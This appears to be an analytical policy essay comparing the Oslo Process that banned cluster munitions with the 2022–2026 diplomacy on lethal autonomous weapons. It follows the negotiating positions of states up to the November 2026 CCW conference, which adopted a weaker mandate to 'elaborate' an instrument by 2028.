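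One difference is that autonomous weapons are harder to define than cluster munitions. An inspector can decide whether a shell is a cluster munition by taking it apart, counting the submunitions and weighing them. Autonomy is a function that many kinds of weapon can have to some degree, and Blanchard notes that states have still not fully agreed on a definition. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the Oslo Process also began without a definition and settled on one only in Dublin. They can also write the rule around human control, as Human Rights Watch proposes, so that nobody has to list the weapons. These are good reasons to start talks without a definition, but they are less help in finishing them, because "meaningful human control" has no obvious equivalent to a limit of ten submunitions.

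The software is also dual-use, since code that lets a drone recognise a vehicle or follow a person has civilian uses. Governments could not ban it as they banned submunitions, but they would not need to, because a treaty could regulate the weapon and how soldiers use it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions likewise leaves explosives and artillery alone. However, an army might be able to remove the human approval step from a drone with a software update, whereas it cannot turn an ordinary shell into a cluster munition by changing a setting.

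That possibility makes verification hard, and none of Human Rights Watch's replies in 2022 dealt with it. The cluster munitions treaty offers a partial answer, because it works without an inspectorate. Its parties report to the UN secretary-general and can ask for clarification of one another's conduct, and campaigners publish an annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*, which Nonproliferation eLearning describes as de facto monitoring by civil society. Physical evidence helps this system, since governments can count stockpiles and deminers can identify duds. But a strike by an autonomous drone may look exactly like one by a piloted drone. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each attack, but outsiders would still depend on the armies to show them the records.

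Many governments also expect autonomous weapons to be very useful. Blanchard notes that they can work where an enemy has cut the radio link to the operator, make up for shortages of soldiers and, if built cheaply, be lost without much regret. The Oslo precedent helps the campaign on this point. Nonproliferation eLearning notes that governments thought cluster munitions were more useful than landmines and caused a smaller humanitarian problem, yet many of them accepted a ban. However, those governments knew how cluster munitions performed, and several already had doubts about them. By joining a ban on some autonomous weapons, they would give up weapons whose value they can only estimate, while possible enemies remained free to develop them.

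The last objection is that autonomous weapons have few visible victims. In the Oslo Process, states that wanted exemptions had to defend them against evidence of actual injuries. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that governments can act without such evidence, though few armies had much to lose by accepting that protocol.

The war in Ukraine has weakened this objection but not removed it. Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons there bring "daily battlefield casualties", so campaigners no longer have to argue about a hypothetical weapon. He does not say how many are civilians. Reports of civilians killed by drones in Ukraine in 2026 would count against the objection only where investigators could show that the machine had selected the target, because deaths where a pilot chose it are evidence about drones in general. The difficulty of verification therefore also makes it hard to identify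 the victims of autonomous weapons. This was less of a problem with cluster munitions, which leave remains on the ground.

### The cluster munitions treaty's record to 2026

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has worked well among its members. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) summarises the latest *Monitor*, which reports that 42 parties have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. By 2022, parties had destroyed 99 percent of declared stocks. There is no confirmed case of a party using, producing or transferring the weapon since joining. Clearing land has been slower. Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* (2025) reports that about 228 square kilometres were cleared in 2024, the most in any year, but that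 no party was on track to meet its clearance obligations by the 2026 review conference.

Membership of the Convention on Cluster Munitions has almost stopped growing. SIPRI, Blanchard's institute, counted 67 parties at the start of 2012, and there were 110 by 2022. Since then Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu have joined and Lithuania has left, bringing the total to 112. Another 12 states have signed but not ratified.

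Lithuania's withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 and was the first by any party. Lithuania had been one of the 25 states behind the November 2006 declaration that led to the Oslo Process. It borders Russia and Belarus. Its departure suggests that a government can support a ban for years and reconsider when it feels threatened, which is also when autonomous weapons would be most tempting.

States outside the treaty still use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The *Monitor* counted at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, making it one of the worst years it has recorded. Of the casualties whose status is known, 87 percent were civilians. A weapon can thus remain in use despite a treaty and many visible victims if the states whose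 armies want it have not joined.

The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024. Congress had renewed a moratorium on exporting them every year since 2009, but President Joe Biden bypassed it under a law that allows exceptions for vital security interests. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026), the State Department told Congress on 6 August 2026 that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine another consignment, containing more than ten million submunitions.

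For some years the treaty seemed to influence countries that had not joined. Nonproliferation eLearning cites the United States, which after 2003 used cluster munitions only once, in Yemen in 2009, and Israel, which had not used them since 2006. Estonia, Finland, Poland and Romania promised not to use them abroad. Stigma may explain some of this restraint, but these governments may also have had little need for the weapon. More recently, however, Israel has resumed production under an American contract, and the *Monitor* found signs that the United States intends to resume production too. It also recorded unconfirmed allegations of new use by Israel and possibly the United States.

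A treaty made without the major powers can therefore disarm its members, including some with large arsenals, and keep them from using the weapon it bans. It has little influence on other states, and appears to have the least during a major war. Human Rights Watch relies on the record of this weaker influence when it argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would affect states outside it.

France's gamble has only partly succeeded, since the use of cluster munitions did not end, but the rejected protocol might not have done much better. Its ban on munitions made before 1980 would not have covered Türkiye's production of the weapons it now wants to send to Ukraine, which began under licences dating from 1987. The ban would have covered more of Ukraine's own arsenal. The Ukrainian delegate said in 2011 that the protocol would prohibit over 60 percent of the country's 700,000 tons of cluster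 munitions. It is doubtful that Ukraine or Russia would have kept to such a rule after February 2022, given that Lithuania left a stricter treaty while at peace.

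## Austria and its partners on autonomous weapons, 2022 to 2026

Austria and its partners have so far pursued a treaty on autonomous weapons in forums that include the major military powers. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the CCW to open negotiations but did not get consensus. From 2022 Austria also worked through the UN General Assembly.

Austria's most prominent diplomat on the subject is Alexander Kmentt, who opposed the cluster munitions protocol in 2011 and is now the country's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. In October 2022 he read out a joint statement by 70 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee. The states called for agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons but did not propose treaty negotiations.

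In 2023 Austria introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, names ten partners: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. It passed the First Committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. In the Assembly, Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and the United States voted for it.

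In April 2024 more than 140 states attended a conference on autonomous weapons that Austria hosted in Vienna. It resembled the meetings on the effects of nuclear weapons that had helped lead to the nuclear ban treaty. But it ended with a summary written by the Austrian chair, and the participants made no commitment to conclude a treaty by a given date, although states had made one in Oslo in February 2007.

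Two more resolutions followed. The first, in 2024, set up informal consultations open to all UN members. The second won 156 votes in the First Committee in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, it urged the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". Kmentt says the resolutions "democratize" the discussion by including countries outside the CCW, and also set expectations for the experts in Geneva. Austria was therefore using the Assembly to press the CCW rather than to replace it.

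Brazil took the lead in Geneva, where the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons, had been drafting elements of a possible instrument since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement by 42 states that called this text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the states as saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, including 66 CCW parties, according to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026).

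In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the most specific plan. Their mandate would have an expert group negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting of the parties (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven wanted the negotiators to start from the experts' elements and settle the remaining disputes during the talks, and did not propose particular prohibitions themselves.

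It is not clear who led this group. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of *The Guardian*'s reporting, calls it Ireland-led, while Løvold presents the proposal as joint. Austria clearly led the efforts of 2022 and 2023, but there is less reason to say it led the 2026 group.

### The two groups of seven

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand belong to both this group and the Oslo core group. All four also sponsored the 2006 proposal for a cluster munitions mandate, so they were making the same kind of request to the same forum 20 years later.

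Belgium dropped out before the Oslo core group formed. Brazil has produced cluster munitions and never joined the convention that bans them, which makes it an unlikely country to carry on the Oslo Process's approach. Panama is the only one of the seven that did not help put forward the 2023 resolution.

Norway, Peru and the Holy See did not join the new group. Norway told the First Committee in October 2026 that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Unlike in 2006, it did not announce an alternative to the CCW.

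Peru played a more important part, though not as a campaigner. Its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, was due to chair the Review Conference committee handling the subject, and on 23 October he circulated a compromise. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that it provided for 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. This kept the seven's central demand, a protocol, and gave negotiators another year.

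The Holy See's best-known contribution was a public appeal by Pope Leo XIV, who urged governments to restrain AI weapons before they became too common to regulate easily and backed the ICRC's call for binding rules within a year. The appeal gave the cause moral support, but less practical help than the Holy See had given the Oslo Process.

The table compares the Oslo core group's method with what the 2026 group proposed.

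| Function | Oslo core group, 2007–2008 | Group of seven, 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The core group wrote every draft | The seven wrote the mandate; a CCW expert group would negotiate the protocol |
| Entry | Only states that endorsed the process could negotiate in Dublin | All CCW parties |
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if agreement failed | Consensus, under CCW practice |
| Deadline | Treaty by the end of 2008 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
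| Hosts | Mostly core group governments | The UN in Geneva |

The deadlines are similar, but the seven would have had much less control. Even if the CCW had accepted their proposal in full, they would have had no more authority over the text than Russia or the United States. They also needed both countries' agreement to begin.

### Support before the Review Conference

On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. Unlike in the vote on the 2023 resolution, the opponents included the United States but not India.

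The vote made support for a treaty look broader than it was, because an "instrument" does not have to be binding. Around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Løvold writes that about a dozen supported the seven's one-year deadline.

Some governments that wanted negotiations did not insist on a treaty. France and Germany joined a call by 50 states on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. At the conference, France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol, according to Politico's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats also told Politico that Israel and the United States resisted binding rules, as did Britain, Japan,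 South Korea and Turkey. These last four had not voted against the resolution in October.

The elements the talks would build on, which the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September, were also weaker than the treaty's supporters wanted. According to the elements, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and armies should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. But the elements do not cover systems where a person chooses the specific target and the timing of the attack, and they contain no new bans. The ICRC wanted negotiators to add bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It said the second ban had wide support in the expert group but was left out of the final text.

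### American and Russian objections

In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. It said governments could apply such a document without waiting for ratifications and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

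These are reasonable arguments for guidelines, but they do not rule out a treaty as well. A protocol could set a few lasting prohibitions while a separate document covered testing and training. If autonomous weapons can make attacks more accurate, that is a reason to write the prohibitions narrowly. The speed argument is hard to reconcile with a timetable that allowed three years for a first version.

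Russia had argued in earlier talks that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, but in Geneva it mostly fought over procedure. It objected to the agenda on Monday 16 November, as it had at the experts' meeting in March 2022, and it would not accept the presence of observers, including the European Union. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day. Delegates continued informally behind closed doors, but by the end of the week they had adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure.

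### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Other news reports confirm the result and Russia's part in it, but not every change of wording.

A clear majority supported Schialer's draft early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The Oslo core group had kept such brackets out of its drafts.

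On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol" that would spell out how existing law applied and develop further rules "where appropriate". Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework treaty. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The meeting was due to end at six that evening. During the night the treaty's supporters made a series of concessions. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to the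 mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday 21 November.

Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland were among the countries that softened their positions in the last hours because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said publicly on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to a Reuters report published by The Straits Times as *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots had taken the opposite view before the conference, calling a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

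The treaty's supporters could have taken that advice, since they also had a veto. But the expert group's mandate was about to expire, and they had no publicly known alternative forum for negotiations. Norway had an alternative ready in 2006, so failure in Geneva would have hurt it less.

### The mandate to 2028

The expert group will now draft, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It may consider whether states need to codify or develop that law. In 2028 it must report to the annual meeting of the parties and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year. The 2027 sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

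The word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties changed the task to formulating elements of an instrument (reproduced in United Nations, 2025), and in 2026 to elaborating the instrument itself. The CCW has thus moved from measures to a complete text over five years, but the parties have not agreed to negotiate in that time.

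Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is mostly right, because either country can still block a binding protocol in 2028. But the Americans had asked for a five-year mandate and a document defined from the start as non-binding. They got a two-year mandate that leaves open whether the document will be binding. An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

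### Article 8, the General Assembly and a standalone process

Supporters of a treaty could still force a negotiating conference within the CCW. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties agrees, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference and invite all states. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and 66 have said that they are ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

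That margin is very small, and some of the 66 might not sign a request that openly overrode Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the CCW, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. A single state therefore could not veto the opening of negotiations, but it could probably still veto the result.

A General Assembly resolution could open negotiations in which states can decide by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. This seems possible given the 163 votes in October, but those states were asking the CCW to negotiate, and some would probably vote against moving the talks elsewhere. Opponents can also now argue that the expert group should finish its work first. Borrie gave a similar warning about discussion mandates in 2006. Kmentt has said that "one single forum is not enough" for the whole subject, but he presented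 the Assembly as an addition to the Geneva talks and hoped the experts' text would become the basis for negotiations.

The third possibility is a standalone process like the one Norway started. Governments could begin one without permission from the CCW or the Assembly, but some would have to be willing to organise and pay for it. Human Rights Watch named both the Ottawa and Oslo processes as models in 2022. After the November conference, Løvold was less specific, writing that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". On the Friday, some campaign groups had already called for a new process outside the current UN framework.

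The governments in the group of seven have been more cautious. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW's ability to deal with modern threats, but it did not say that it would leave.

On 30 November, the foreign affairs committee of Austria's parliament unanimously asked the government to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over critical functions such as choosing targets and using force, according to the parliamentary press release *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (APA-OTS, 2026). It also wanted an international legal framework for all other autonomous weapons and a common EU position. The Greens proposed a national ban as well, but Gudrun Kugler of the conservative People's Party had doubts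 about Austria acting alone. The foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said she already regarded the issue as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy.

The committee asked for this work to be done multilaterally, "particularly" within the UN. This left room for a standalone process, but the committee did not request one. As of early December, no government appears to have offered to host a first conference.
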